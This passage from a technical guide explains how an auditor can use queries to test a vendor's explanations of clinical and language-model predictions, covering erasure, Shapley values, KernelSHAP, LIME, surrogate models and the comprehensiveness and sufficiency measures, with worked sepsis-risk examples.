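A bigger difficulty is deciding which patients count as similar. In this example the effect is always 0.40 times the share of similar patients with a normal lactate. If the comparison group is emergency patients in general, perhaps 95% have a normal lactate and the effect is 0.38. If it is patients with equally fast breathing and low blood pressure, perhaps only 10% do, and the effect falls to 0.04 even though the model is the same.

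Pham and colleagues regard this as a serious defect. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gave the word "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average was practically the original output and the word scored close to zero. The score stayed close to zero each of the three times they randomised the classifier's final weights. A score that doesn't depend on the classifier's weights can't show what the classifier relies on, but it does measure how much the word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses lactate at all should compare its output for high lactate with its output for normal lactate.

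A vendor's attributions measure each fact's effect against a baseline, such as the ImmunoScore's training patients. When an auditor removes a fact, whatever replaces it has to match that baseline before the auditor's number can be compared with the vendor's.

### When a missing test is a signal

In the example, leaving lactate blank produced a lower risk (0.12) than entering a normal value (0.20). This is a sensible pattern for a model to learn, because doctors tend to order a lactate when a patient looks ill. Patients without the test are therefore healthier on average, and its absence predicts a good outcome. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

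Deleting the lactate result removes two facts at once, that the result was high and that someone ordered the test. The first accounts for 0.40 of the 0.48 effect and the second for 0.08. If the patient's lactate had been normal, deleting it would have lowered the predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.12, and the auditor would have reported that a normal lactate raised the risk of sepsis. That report would describe the model correctly, but a doctor would almost certainly misread it.

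The auditor can separate the two in a written note by sending one version that omits lactate and another that describes the result as pending. Some of the edits that Matton and colleagues generated for medical exam questions hid a result but still mentioned the test, apparently by accident. One deleted the number of breathing pauses in a sleep study but left the sentence in which the doctor advised the study. Another replaced the finding of a dilated bile duct with a statement that the ultrasound findings were unknown. Other edits removed every trace of a finding, so the removals did not all measure the same thing.

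If the vendor's software replaces missing results with estimates, as the ImmunoScore's does, an auditor who leaves a result blank measures only the effect of swapping the real result for the estimate. The auditor cannot test the effect of a missing result.

### Facts that reveal each other

Suppose the auditor deletes "type 2 diabetes" from a note but leaves metformin, a common diabetes drug, in the medication list, and the model's output barely changes. The model may not use the diagnosis, may have inferred it from the metformin, or may have relied on the metformin all along. Averaging the output over likely values of the diagnosis doesn't help, because a patient on metformin very probably has diabetes, so the diagnosis would score close to zero whether or not the model uses it.

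The usual remedy is to remove the whole family of related facts together. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) does this by removing or rewriting a suspicious family of evidence and scoring the same candidate diagnoses again. Suppose a model's predicted risk is 0.50 when the record includes a diabetes diagnosis and metformin, 0.48 without the diagnosis, 0.47 without metformin and 0.30 without either. The single removals suggest that diabetes hardly matters, but removing both lowers the risk by 0.20. The auditor then knows that the family matters but not which member the model uses, so they can test a claim about "the patient's diabetes" but not one about metformin.

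Families of related facts can be hard to recognise. When Matton and colleagues had a language model list the separate facts in exam questions, it listed one patient's chest pain, sweating and nausea twice, once as his symptoms and once as his reason for coming to hospital. In another case, an edit meant to hide a patient's sex changed "a 34-year-old man" to "a 34-year-old" but left "he" and "his" in the rest of the text. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several facts at once in future work.

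### Patients who could not exist

Some facts can't be changed without changing others. If a note records a pregnancy, changing the patient's sex to male produces a patient who could not exist, and so does lowering the systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. The model will still return an answer, but that answer is weak evidence of how the model behaves with real patients.

Fixed templates cause the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a sentence giving age, sex and race in front of exam questions. The age defaulted to 45 when the question did not open with a patient's age. They warn that this could place a 45-year-old in front of a case about a newborn, so they describe the method as a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention. In one of their examples, the sentence about a 45-year-old patient precedes a question about the statistics of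 a research study.

An audit can avoid this problem by starting from a note that never contained the fact. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) begins with a case that has no social or demographic details and adds one phrase at a time, such as a need for an interpreter, without changing the symptoms or vital signs. Both versions describe possible patients. This method suits background details better than a lactate result, because in a real note the result may have shaped the doctor's later comments and the treatment.

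For measurements, the auditor can limit replacements to values that fit the rest of the record. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 altered hospital notes, each with one vital sign or demographic detail changed. The new vital signs came in equal numbers from five severity bands, so a researcher can see how a model's output changes from band to band instead of getting one average. If one fact cannot be changed alone, the auditor has to change a coherent group of facts and report the result for the group.

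Removing a region of an image is harder still. An auditor can test whether a chest X-ray model responds to a chest drain by covering the drain with a black rectangle, but real X-rays do not contain black rectangles. Kim and colleagues recount that computer vision researchers first drew replacement pixels from a bell curve, which did not match real pixels, and later used a generative model to fill in plausible content. Pham and colleagues object that the generated results either looked unnatural or provided only one version of each image.

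Even a perfect repair would leave a medical problem, because doctors insert chest drains to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. If the repair removes only the drain, the image shows an untreated collapsed lung, and if it also restores the lung, the auditor has removed two findings. It makes sense to try both a plain cover and a painted repair, and then to cover an equally large region elsewhere in the same image as a check.

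### The unfamiliar-input objection

The black rectangle illustrates a general objection to erasure. A model learns from complete sentences, notes and images, so an input with part of it erased may be unlike anything in its training data. If the output changes, the model may be reacting to the unusual input rather than to the missing fact.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the film-review sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun". Their classifier rated it positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a meaningless padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, so the comma appeared to contribute about nine percentage points to the positive rating. Averaging over likely replacement words reduces the problem, because replacements that read naturally get most of the weight. Across 500 interpretations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received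 an average score of 0.175 with padding and 0.053 with averaging.

They also compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring words in a sentence one by one, up to a fifth of the sentence, and plotting the model's probability. A better method makes the probability drop sooner, so the area under the curve is smaller. Averaging had an area of 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding.

Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then showed that the test favoured averaging because BERT had supplied the replacement words for both the scores and the test. When they deleted words in the test instead, averaging did worse, with an area of 0.473 against 0.424 for plain deletion. They then retrained the classifier on texts without the top-scoring words, so that its training included gaps. The only significant difference in six such comparisons favoured plain deletion. If an auditor checks a vendor's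 ranking by deleting facts, the check will likewise favour rankings that the vendor produced by deletion.

It would be a mistake to conclude that strangeness never matters. Pham and colleagues removed single words from the inputs of classifiers trained for one task. When they removed about half the words at once, as the explanation method LIME does, realistic replacements did improve the scores in the retraining tests. The kind of model makes a large difference too. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altered film-review sentences looked abnormal to their two versions of Gemma-2b, counting a sentence as abnormal if the model found it less likely than 99% of the originals. These are the results when contrastive erasure chose which words to alter:

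| Treatment of the chosen words | Abnormal to the task-trained version | Abnormal to the general version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" marker | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Replaced with a "masked word" marker | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 0.9% to 2.0% | 1.3% to 10.9% |

A hosted chatbot is more like the general version, so the objection is strong there, especially against redaction marks. The percentages are probably too high for a clinical audit, because they are averages over changes to 10% to 50% of a short sentence, and deleting one result from a two-page note disturbs the text far less. The measure also covers only the style of the text, so a fluent note about a pregnant man could pass it.

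The auditor can estimate the effect of strangeness by deleting, in the same way as the lactate line, a few lines that should not matter, such as the patient's ward or the name of a normal test. If those deletions move the risk by 0.05, strangeness could explain most of a lactate effect of 0.06 but little of an effect of 0.48.

An auditor can also compare the results of several replacements. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods under seven replacement methods. All seven gave similar rankings for the task-trained version of the model, but only the three language-model editors agreed with one another for the general version. That counts in favour of realistic rewriting, though the three editors had the same kind of training and might share errors. In the lactate example, the effects are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.48. The auditor can say with some confidence that the high result raised the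 risk, but should report the size as a range or name the comparison used. If the sign differed between replacements, the claim that lactate "raised the risk" would be too vague to confirm unless it named the replacement.

### Comparing removals of different size

Removal tests unfairly favor long lists of cited facts, because removing seven facts will usually change the output more than removing two, whichever facts they are. Sufficiency tests, which keep only the cited facts and check whether the output stays the same, also favor longer lists, because a longer list keeps more of the record.

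*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this bias in an existing pair of tests that treat each word's attribution as its probability of being kept. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on sufficiency, while four standard gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and scored no more than 0.089. The random attributions scored higher only because they kept more of the review.

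Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. If the m words have attributions s between 0 and 1, they raise each attribution to a power α, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where π is the share to be kept. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this control, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods on both of the main models they tested. The result for comprehensiveness, where the test removes the cited evidence, was less reassuring. Random attributions still beat at least two real methods on each model, so equalising the amount of text doesn't make every test discriminating.

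The procedure blanks out the model's internal representations of words, which an auditor with only query access cannot do. The auditor can still apply the principle by replacing equal numbers of inputs. The ImmunoScore's sample screen lists seven of the 22 inputs as increasing the risk, so the fair comparison is between replacing those seven and replacing random sets of seven from the other fifteen. In a written note, the sets of replaced text should also be about the same length.

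### Having a language model rewrite the note

Realistic rewriting by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly leave it to language models. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the facts in each of 30 medical exam questions and then rewrite the question once for every fact, removing that fact so that a reader could no longer determine it and keeping everything else the same. This produced 314 altered questions. They removed clinical facts rather than changing them because the meaning of a change is hard to judge. For example, the correct answer may or may not change if a patient's heart pumps out 35% of its blood with each beat instead of 30%.

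In a manual check of 50 altered questions, 10% had errors. One edit deleted an ultrasound finding, so the question asked about "this adnexal mass" without having mentioned one. Another was supposed to remove the vital signs but also removed the body mass index.

An edit can also subtly change the meaning of the text that remains. In one of their sample edits, GPT-4o deleted a sentence about a cough that had lasted two months. The next sentence says that the patient lost 3.2 kg "in that time", which originally meant the two months but now seems to mean the four weeks of back pain mentioned earlier. The patient now appears to have lost the weight about twice as fast, so a change in the model's answer could come from the faster weight loss instead of the missing cough.

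According to *DeVisE*, even when a language model only had to extract vital signs from admission notes, it got about 5% of them wrong, and the developers corrected all the errors by hand.

Changing a case so that a different answer becomes correct is much harder than removing a fact. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six language models to do this with the smallest plausible change, and only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. One success raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. One failed attempt changed a man with bowel disease into a woman, and the answer stayed the same. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded 63.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of most of the changes, including many of its own, and MedGemma judged the rest. No clinician reviewed the changes, so even the successes are uncertain.

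An auditor can ask clinicians to tell the rewritten notes from the originals without knowing which are which. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which one licensed expert and several language models could not consistently tell 50 real patient records from 50 altered ones. A blind test catches notes that look artificial, but it would not catch the faster weight loss, which reads naturally. Someone has to compare the two versions line by line to find that kind of change.

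## Features that act together: interactions, Shapley values and surrogate models

Removing one fact at a time gives misleading results when either of two facts is enough to raise the risk. Suppose a hosted model returns a sepsis risk of 0.1 for a patient with neither a fever nor a raised white cell count, and 0.8 for a patient with either or both. If a patient has both, removing either one alone leaves the risk at 0.8. Both findings therefore score zero, although together they add 0.7 to the risk. An auditor who trusted these scores would wrongly reject a vendor's claim that the two findings raised the risk.

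The opposite problem arises when two findings matter only together. A stricter model might return a risk of 0.8 for a patient with both findings and 0.1 for everyone else. Removing either finding then lowers the risk by 0.7, so the two scores add up to 1.4, twice the increase they are supposed to explain. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example of "never fails", which is praise even though neither word is positive by itself.

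Both cases are interactions, meaning that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Write ν for the model's output when the record contains only the findings in brackets. The auditor can measure the interaction of two findings with four queries:

$$I = \nu(\text{both}) - \nu(\text{fever}) - \nu(\text{white count}) + \nu(\text{neither})$$

The result is −0.7 for the model that needs either finding and +0.7 for the model that needs both. A negative value suggests that the findings are redundant, and a positive value suggests that they are jointly necessary.

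A small interaction can be an artefact of the scale used to measure it. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 0.1 with neither of two findings, and each finding multiplies the odds by six. The risk is then 0.4 with one finding and 0.8 with both. The interaction is 0.1 in probability but zero in log-odds, so the auditor should use the scale on which the vendor states its attributions.

### Shapley values

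Shapley values are the usual way to divide a joint effect between features, and they are the basis of SHAP, the method behind the ImmunoScore's list of factors. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To calculate them, the auditor starts with an empty record, adds the findings one by one and notes how much each changes the output. A finding's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all possible orders of adding the findings.

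Two findings can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first, the fever or the white count, adds 0.7, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.35, and the two values add up to the 0.7 to be explained.

For a record with a set Q of q features, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give the value of feature j as

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{C \subseteq Q \setminus \{j\}} \binom{q-1}{|C|}^{-1} \big(\nu(C \cup \{j\}) - \nu(C)\big)$$

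The sum covers every set C of the other features, and the final bracket is the change when j joins C. The other factors give every set size the same total weight.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. The values add up to the total, and features that always make the same difference get the same value. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero. When two games are added together, each feature's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games. An auditor can check the first property without queries, since a vendor's SHAP values and baseline must add up to the patient's score.

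However, an equal split can hide what a clinician would want to know. In the model that needs both findings, fever and white count also get 0.35 each, because whichever is added second raises the risk by the full 0.7. Suppose the thermometer was faulty and the patient had no fever. Correcting the record would leave the first model's risk at 0.8 but lower the stricter model's to 0.1. The two models have identical Shapley values, so the auditor also needs the interaction to distinguish them.

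### Sampling subsets with KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features. A record with 25 yes-or-no inputs has 33,554,432 subsets, which would take 388 days at one query per second. If the model returned only labels and the auditor collected 88 answers per subset, as in the earlier example of sampling noise, the audit would need almost 3 billion queries. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) notes that running the model usually takes far more computation than the rest of the calculation, so practical methods try to use as few subsets as possible.

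KernelSHAP draws a random sample of subsets. For each one, the auditor keeps the chosen features, replaces the others and queries the model. The software then fits a linear model, which gives every feature a number and predicts the output by adding up the numbers of the features present. It forces this sum to match the real output for both the empty and the full record. In the fit, a subset C counts with the weight

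$$w(C) = \frac{q-1}{\binom{q}{|C|}\,|C|\,(q-|C|)}$$

With these weights, a fit to all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values, while a fit to a sample gives estimates. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they come closest to showing what one feature does by itself. With 25 features, about 28% of the subsets drawn contain a single feature or all but one.

A common improvement is paired sampling, in which the auditor also queries the complement of each subset, the record with exactly the other features present. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, this significantly reduces the variance of the estimates. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that PermutationSHAP, a related method that adds the features in random orders, gives the exact values from a single order and its reverse if no interaction involves more than two features.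 For 25 inputs, that takes 50 queries.

If the condition about interactions doesn't hold, averaging an order with its reverse can give the wrong values. Suppose a fast heart rate would also raise the risk to 0.8, so any one of the three findings is enough. In the order fever, white count, heart rate, the fever gets the whole 0.7, and in the reverse order the heart rate gets it. The averages are 0.35, 0 and 0.35, but the correct Shapley value is 0.23 for each. An auditor should therefore try several orders and check whether the results agree.

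KernelSHAP often needs many samples for an accurate estimate (*FastSHAP*, 2021). Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for the estimate's uncertainty, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. In their example with four features, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples. An auditor can use the formula to put a margin of error on each attribution before comparing it with the vendor's.

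These counts assume one fixed replacement for each absent input. If the auditor averages over 100 reference patients instead, the 50 queries become almost 5,000, and the attributions depend on which patients the auditor chooses.

### How LIME differs

LIME also hides random combinations of features and fits a linear model to the outputs, but gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses a typical weight, exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original and σ is a width the user chooses. LIME's numbers don't have to add up to the total effect.

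The width can decide the answer. Take the number of missing findings as the distance and set the width to 1. In the model where either finding is enough, LIME gives each finding about 0.04. If the width is so large that all four versions count equally, it gives each 0.35. A narrow setting makes LIME behave much like single erasure:

| Method | Either finding is enough | Both findings are needed |
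|---|---|---|
| Removing one finding | 0 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| LIME with a width of 1 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Interaction of the two | −0.70 | +0.70 |

The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to a hosted model's answers. The auditor can check it by comparing its predictions with the hosted model's outputs. Using the Shapley values, the linear model predicts a risk of 0.45 for a patient with only a fever, but the hosted models return 0.8 and 0.1. Errors that large mean that the features interact.

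Some methods look for interactions directly. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends KernelSHAP's weighted fit to interaction scores. *SPEX* relies on the observation that a few interactions often determine most of a language model's output, but it still takes tens of thousands of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits decision trees to the outputs for altered inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. This surrogate reproduced the outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score. *ProxySPEX* uses about a tenth as many queries as *SPEX*, which is still thousands for one note.

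### A sentence-level surrogate

For a long prompt, training a surrogate once can be cheaper than querying the hosted model afresh for every explanation. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) first collect 20,000 prompts and responses from the model under audit. They split the texts into sentences and train a small network to score each pair of prompt and response with an "energy", which is lower when the two fit together better. They train it to give real pairs a lower energy than false ones, such as a prompt with a human's answer or part of a prompt with part of another prompt's response.

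They then train a second network to explain a chosen sentence of the response. It selects prompt sentences that fit the chosen sentence well and leaves out those that fit it badly, with a penalty for selecting too many. After training, an explanation needs no further queries. Their version of LIME needs 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences, so explaining 20 such prompts takes as many queries as the surrogate's 20,000. That figure excludes an optional training step that sends shortened prompts to the hosted model.

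To test faithfulness, they had two open-weight models write biographies from lists of facts. They prompted each model with only the selected facts, then with only the rest, and measured how strongly the new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the difference between the two results, so higher is better:

| Source of the selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
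| LIME, using queries only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The tested model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate clearly beat random choice but was slightly worse than LIME on both models. The results depended heavily on the measure. When Rezaee and colleagues scored the Llama results by similarity of meaning, LIME's difference was 0.301 and the surrogate's only 0.023. The methods could also select different numbers of facts, which makes the comparison less fair.

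Rezaee and colleagues audited one hosted model, GPT-4o mini, but tested only whether other language models agreed with the surrogate's choices. The sentence the surrogate ranked highest was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest-scoring sentences 75% of the time. This is evidence that the surrogate's explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to GPT-4o mini. A more basic concern is that the surrogate learns mainly from ordinary prompts and responses. It may learn that a raised lactate and a diagnosis of sepsis tend to occur together without learning whether the lactate changed the diagnosis. Rezaee and colleagues themselves call their attributions observational rather than causal.

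### An open model in place of the hosted one

Picov and Goru need only one query to the hosted model. They send the full prompt to GPT-4o mini, save its answer and do everything else on Qwen-8B, a smaller open-weight model. They hide different parts of the prompt and calculate how likely Qwen is to write GPT-4o mini's answer each time. A LIME-style fit, using a distance that accounts for word positions, turns the changes in likelihood into attributions. The final scores have no plus or minus sign, so an auditor can't use them to confirm a claim that a finding lowered the risk.

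In their main comparison, they marked the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions and checked how well the attributions recovered them. They compared their method with gSMILE, which sends every altered prompt to the hosted model. With 60 altered prompts per question, Qwen's attributions had an average F1 score of 0.508, compared with 0.368 for gSMILE. F1 combines the share of marked words that a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

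Picov and Goru also tested the method on questions for which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. When there were two or three sentences to choose from, its F1 score was 0.927, compared with 0.848 for removing one sentence at a time. With 9 to 11 sentences, the scores were 0.455 and 0.272. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they tried several settings and reported the best for each group of questions.

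The bigger problem is that both tests compare the attributions with people's choices, so they measure only plausibility. Picov and Goru did not check whether removing the same words had the same effect on GPT-4o mini.

### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

An auditor can also look for a small edit that reverses the hosted model's answer. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, split the prompt into short pieces, blank out some of them and have another language model fill the gaps. They send the edited prompt to the model under audit and score how much the new answer contradicts the original, or how much less helpful it is. In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" reversed Llama 3.1 8B's answer.

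The simpler method, m-CELL, edits each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the edit with the best score and repeats this on the remaining pieces. For a prompt with 40 pieces, this can require 820 edited prompts. CELL instead divides a fixed budget of queries between new edits and promising earlier ones. The number of queries it used levelled off as documents got longer.

They tested both methods on 500 prompts about moral questions, using two Llama models. When the aim was a contradiction, CELL succeeded for 58% to 71% of prompts on the 8B model and 66% to 79% on the 70B model, depending on the length of the pieces. The number of words changed was roughly 19% to 32% of the prompt's length. In a separate comparison on the 8B model, CELL's edits produced answers that contradicted the original 75% to 85% of the time, while asking a language model to write a suitable edit did so 12% to 15% of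 the time.

Some of these successes could be due to random variation, because a search through many edits is likely to find one that appears to work by chance. The auditor should check by resending both versions several times.

An edit that changes two pieces can reveal redundancy that erasing one piece at a time misses. In the fever example, though, m-CELL's first round would show no effect, and the method might keep an irrelevant edit before replacing both findings. To see which changes were needed, the auditor should undo them one at a time.

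### Measuring agreement with a stand-in

An attribution computed on another model is evidence about the hosted model only to the extent that the two models respond similarly to the same removals. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity for eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They asked every model the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time and scored each sentence by the change in the log-odds of the answer. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a linear fit to the other model's scores.

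| Measure of agreement | Median, all pairs | Median, open and hosted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Effects of removing sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Effects of removing words | 0.168 | 0.130 |

Two models can therefore give similar answers while depending on different parts of the text, especially at the level of words. This is a serious problem for single-word attributions like those Picov and Goru computed.

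Noise explains little of the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the runs, they found that even the least repeatable pair of models could have reached an r² of at least 0.913. Shuffling one model's scores among sentences matched on role, position and both models' answers still gave an r² of 0.175, because removing the question moves every model away from its answer. With only the passage sentences, the shuffled r² fell to 0.017, while the real r² was still 0.404. An auditor should likewise leave the instructions and the question out of the comparison.

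Results varied widely around the average. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly the open model Qwen 2.5-14B relied on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o on 63% of the top third, so part of the agreement was easy to achieve. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models relied on the same sentence.

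A stand-in is least useful for explaining the hosted model's mistakes, which a hospital would most want to understand. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even on prompts where Qwen relied strongly on one sentence.

An auditor can check a stand-in for clinical work by removing 20 facts, one at a time, from each of 50 notes, running every version through both models and calculating r² between the changes in their outputs. This takes 1,050 queries to the hosted model if it reports log-probabilities. If it returns only labels, the check takes 92,400 queries at 88 answers per version, which cancels much of the saving from using a stand-in. The auditor also has to repeat the check periodically. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but their correlation with a run from about two months earlier was 0.925,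 because the hosted model had changed.

### Choosing a method

For a risk score with 25 inputs, the auditor should query the hosted model directly. PermutationSHAP with ten orders and their reverses takes at most 482 queries if each removed input is replaced with a fixed value, and the spread between orders shows whether larger interactions are a problem. Removing each input and each pair takes 326 queries and will find redundant pairs such as fever and white count.

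A two-page note has too many facts for this, so it makes sense to group them first, for example into eight groups that include vital signs, blood results and medication. Eight groups have 256 subsets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values if the model reports log-probabilities. If it returns only labels, going through the groups in one order and then in reverse takes 16 versions of the note, or about 1,400 queries at 88 answers per version. The auditor can then test single facts within the groups that matter, and can use an open model to choose which facts to try, as long as the effects are confirmed on the hosted model. CELL is better for finding out whether a small change would reverse the diagnosis, if a clinician checks the edit.

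The auditor can divide an image into about a dozen meaningful regions and use KernelSHAP or LIME on those. Twelve regions have 4,096 subsets, but PermutationSHAP with ten orders and their reverses needs at most 222 queries. On a chest X-ray, hiding matching regions of both lungs together is also worthwhile, because signs of pneumonia in one lung may keep the score high when the auditor hides the other.

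## Turning an explanation into claims that queries can refute

An auditor has to work out what a vendor is claiming in an explanation before comparing it with measured effects. Suppose a rationale reads, "The risk is high because of very fast breathing and a raised lactate." A reader could take this to mean that both findings contributed to the score, that they were the main reasons for it, or that nothing else mattered. A result that refutes one of these claims can be compatible with another.

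| Claim | What queries should show if it is true | What refutes it | What does not refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate contributed to the score | Replacing the lactate changes the score, alone or together with related facts | No change, even when the auditor also replaces every fact that could stand in for lactate | No change when the auditor replaces lactate alone |
| Lactate was the main reason | No other fact has a larger effect | Another fact has a clearly larger effect under the same method | Other facts also have effects |
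| Lactate raised the risk | The risk falls when the vendor's reference value replaces the result | The risk rises | The risk rises with a different reference value |
| Only the listed factors mattered | Changing any other fact leaves the score the same | An unlisted fact changes the score | A listed factor turns out to have no effect |
| The model does not use sex | Changing only the recorded sex never changes the score | A change that recurs when the auditor repeats the query | Men and women have different average scores |
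| The vendor trained the model on such patients | Nothing in particular | No query result | Poor accuracy on such patients |

The claim that a factor contributed is hard to refute because redundant facts can each score zero even if they contributed, and noise hides small effects. Detecting a fall from 92% to 90% takes about 3,200 answers per version. It helps to ask the vendor how large a contribution must be to appear on the list.

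Whether a factor was the main reason can depend on how the auditor groups the facts. Suppose a raised lactate adds 0.3 to a patient's risk, and having a fever, a raised white cell count or both adds 0.5 in total. For a patient with all three, replacing the lactate lowers the risk by 0.3, while replacing only the fever or only the white count changes nothing. Lactate therefore looks like the main reason, but replacing the fever and white count together lowers the risk by 0.5. The auditor should agree on the grouping with the vendor before sending any queries.

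Few vendors explicitly claim that only the listed factors mattered. A ranked list may include only the largest few, whereas a prose rationale tends to imply that it is complete. If a vendor does claim completeness, a single unlisted fact that affects the model's output refutes the claim, provided the effect recurs in fresh queries.

One counterexample refutes the claim that a model does not use an attribute, but no number of passed tests proves it. If changing the recorded sex doesn't change the score for any of 300 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95% confident that it affects the score for fewer than 1% of such records. This tests only whether the model uses that field. Even if a model never receives a patient's sex, sex may still influence the score through other measurements, such as creatinine, which tends to be higher in men. The vendor should make clear whether it denies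 only the use of the field or this indirect influence as well.

An auditor cannot determine through queries alone which patients a vendor used for training, because two vendors could train on different patients and end up with models that return the same score for every record. Poor accuracy on children might mean that the training data contained no children, or that it contained many with unreliable diagnoses. The auditor needs the vendor's documents to find out which. If the hospital has records of children with known outcomes, the auditor can measure the model's accuracy on them, which is probably what the hospital wanted to know.

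### Removing the cited facts and keeping only them

In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed two measures for a whole set of cited evidence. Write E for the cited facts, x¬E for the record without them and x<sub>E</sub> for a record that contains nothing else. With q(t | x) as the model's output for the target, as before, the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(E) = q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg E})$$

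$$\text{sufficiency}(E) = q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{E})$$

Suppose a model gives a sepsis risk of 0.60 and the explanation cites lactate and blood pressure. The risk falls to 0.25 without those two facts, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. It is 0.55 with only those two facts, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness would mean the risk rose when the facts cited to explain it were removed.

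The two measures are more informative together:

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The cited facts account for most of the output |
| Low | Low | The cited facts are enough, but other facts can replace them |
| High | High | The cited facts matter, but so does something the explanation left out |
| Low | High | The cited facts contributed little |

Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency detects padding. If a vendor adds ten irrelevant facts to an explanation that cites two influential ones, comprehensiveness hardly changes and sufficiency stays low, so the auditor also has to test the cited facts one at a time.

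Both measures also need the comparison with equally many random facts described earlier, which DeYoung and colleagues made with random words. For a model that checked factual claims against a text, they ranked words by attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. Removing the top-ranked words gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words, so attention was almost useless as an explanation there. LIME scored 0.212.

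On film reviews, attention matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, but it scored lower on comprehensiveness, the removal test (0.129 against 0.187). An auditor who chose between them by agreement with people would have picked the explanation that did worse on that test.

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, turned the random comparison into a ratio when testing explanations of forecasts about clinical trials. If R is a random set with as many passages as E, the ratios are

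$$\frac{\text{comprehensiveness}(E)}{\text{average comprehensiveness}(R)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{average sufficiency}(R)}{\text{sufficiency}(E)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the cited passages are no better than random ones. If random pairs of facts in the sepsis example have an average comprehensiveness of 0.05 and an average sufficiency of 0.40, the ratios are 7 and 8. Ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If removing random pairs changed the risk by only 0.005, the first ratio would be 70 for the same two facts, so the auditor should publish the differences as well.

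The choice of random facts matters too. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) masked the ten most important values that their model had cited, which moved its prediction by an average of 0.32. Masking ten randomly chosen values moved it by 0.065. The difference is clear, but a random draw from a medical record can include many values that nobody would expect to matter. A harder test would compare the effect of masking the cited results with that of masking other abnormal results from the same patient.

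Readers also have to check whether a high score in a study is good or bad. Palacios and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.95, meaning that the cited values alone reproduced the prediction, but under the definition in *ERASER* the same score would mean that those values alone had failed to reproduce it.

If the model returns only a diagnosis, the auditor can count how many of the k cited facts change the answer when removed:

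$$\text{share of decisive facts} = \frac{\text{number of cited facts whose removal changes the answer}}{k}$$

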